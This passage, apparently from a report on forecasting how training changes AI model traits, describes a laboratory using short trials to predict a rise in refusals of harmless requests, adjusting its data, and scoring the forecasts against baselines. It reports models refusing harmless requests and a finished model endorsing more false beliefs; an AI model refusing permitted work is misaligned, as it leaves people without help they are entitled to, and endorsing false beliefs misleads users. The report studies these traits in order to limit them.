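| False beliefs endorsed | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +3 |

The first trial lasts 100 steps and raises refusals of harmless requests by four points. In the laboratory's earlier runs, the final change was about three times the change in the trial, so it forecasts a rise of 12 points, which is over the limit. The laboratory replaces a fifth of the data with helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a second trial, refusals rise by only two points, so the forecast falls to six points and the laboratory goes ahead with full training.

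The final forecasts miss by 1.5 points on average, compared with 2.0 for using the average of earlier runs as the forecast and 3.25 for predicting no change. The final forecasts beat the average of earlier runs only because they are more accurate on over-refusal. On the other three traits, they miss by 1.7 points, while the average of earlier runs misses by 1.3.

The forecasts also give the laboratory no warning of the one limit that the model exceeds. Suppose the laboratory had put the chances of exceeding the four limits at 10%, 30%, 15% and 10%, in the order of the table, and that earlier runs had exceeded a quarter of their limits. Its Brier score would be 0.23, worse than the 0.19 it would have scored by forecasting 25% for every limit. The laboratory learns that the model now endorses more false beliefs only when it tests the finished model, and it still has to fix that before release.

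One run with four traits is too little to judge a forecasting method, so the laboratory should keep scoring forecasts over many runs. It also did not find out whether the original data would have raised refusals by 12 points, because the warning led it to change the plan. To check such warnings, it could occasionally complete a rejected run without deploying the resulting model.
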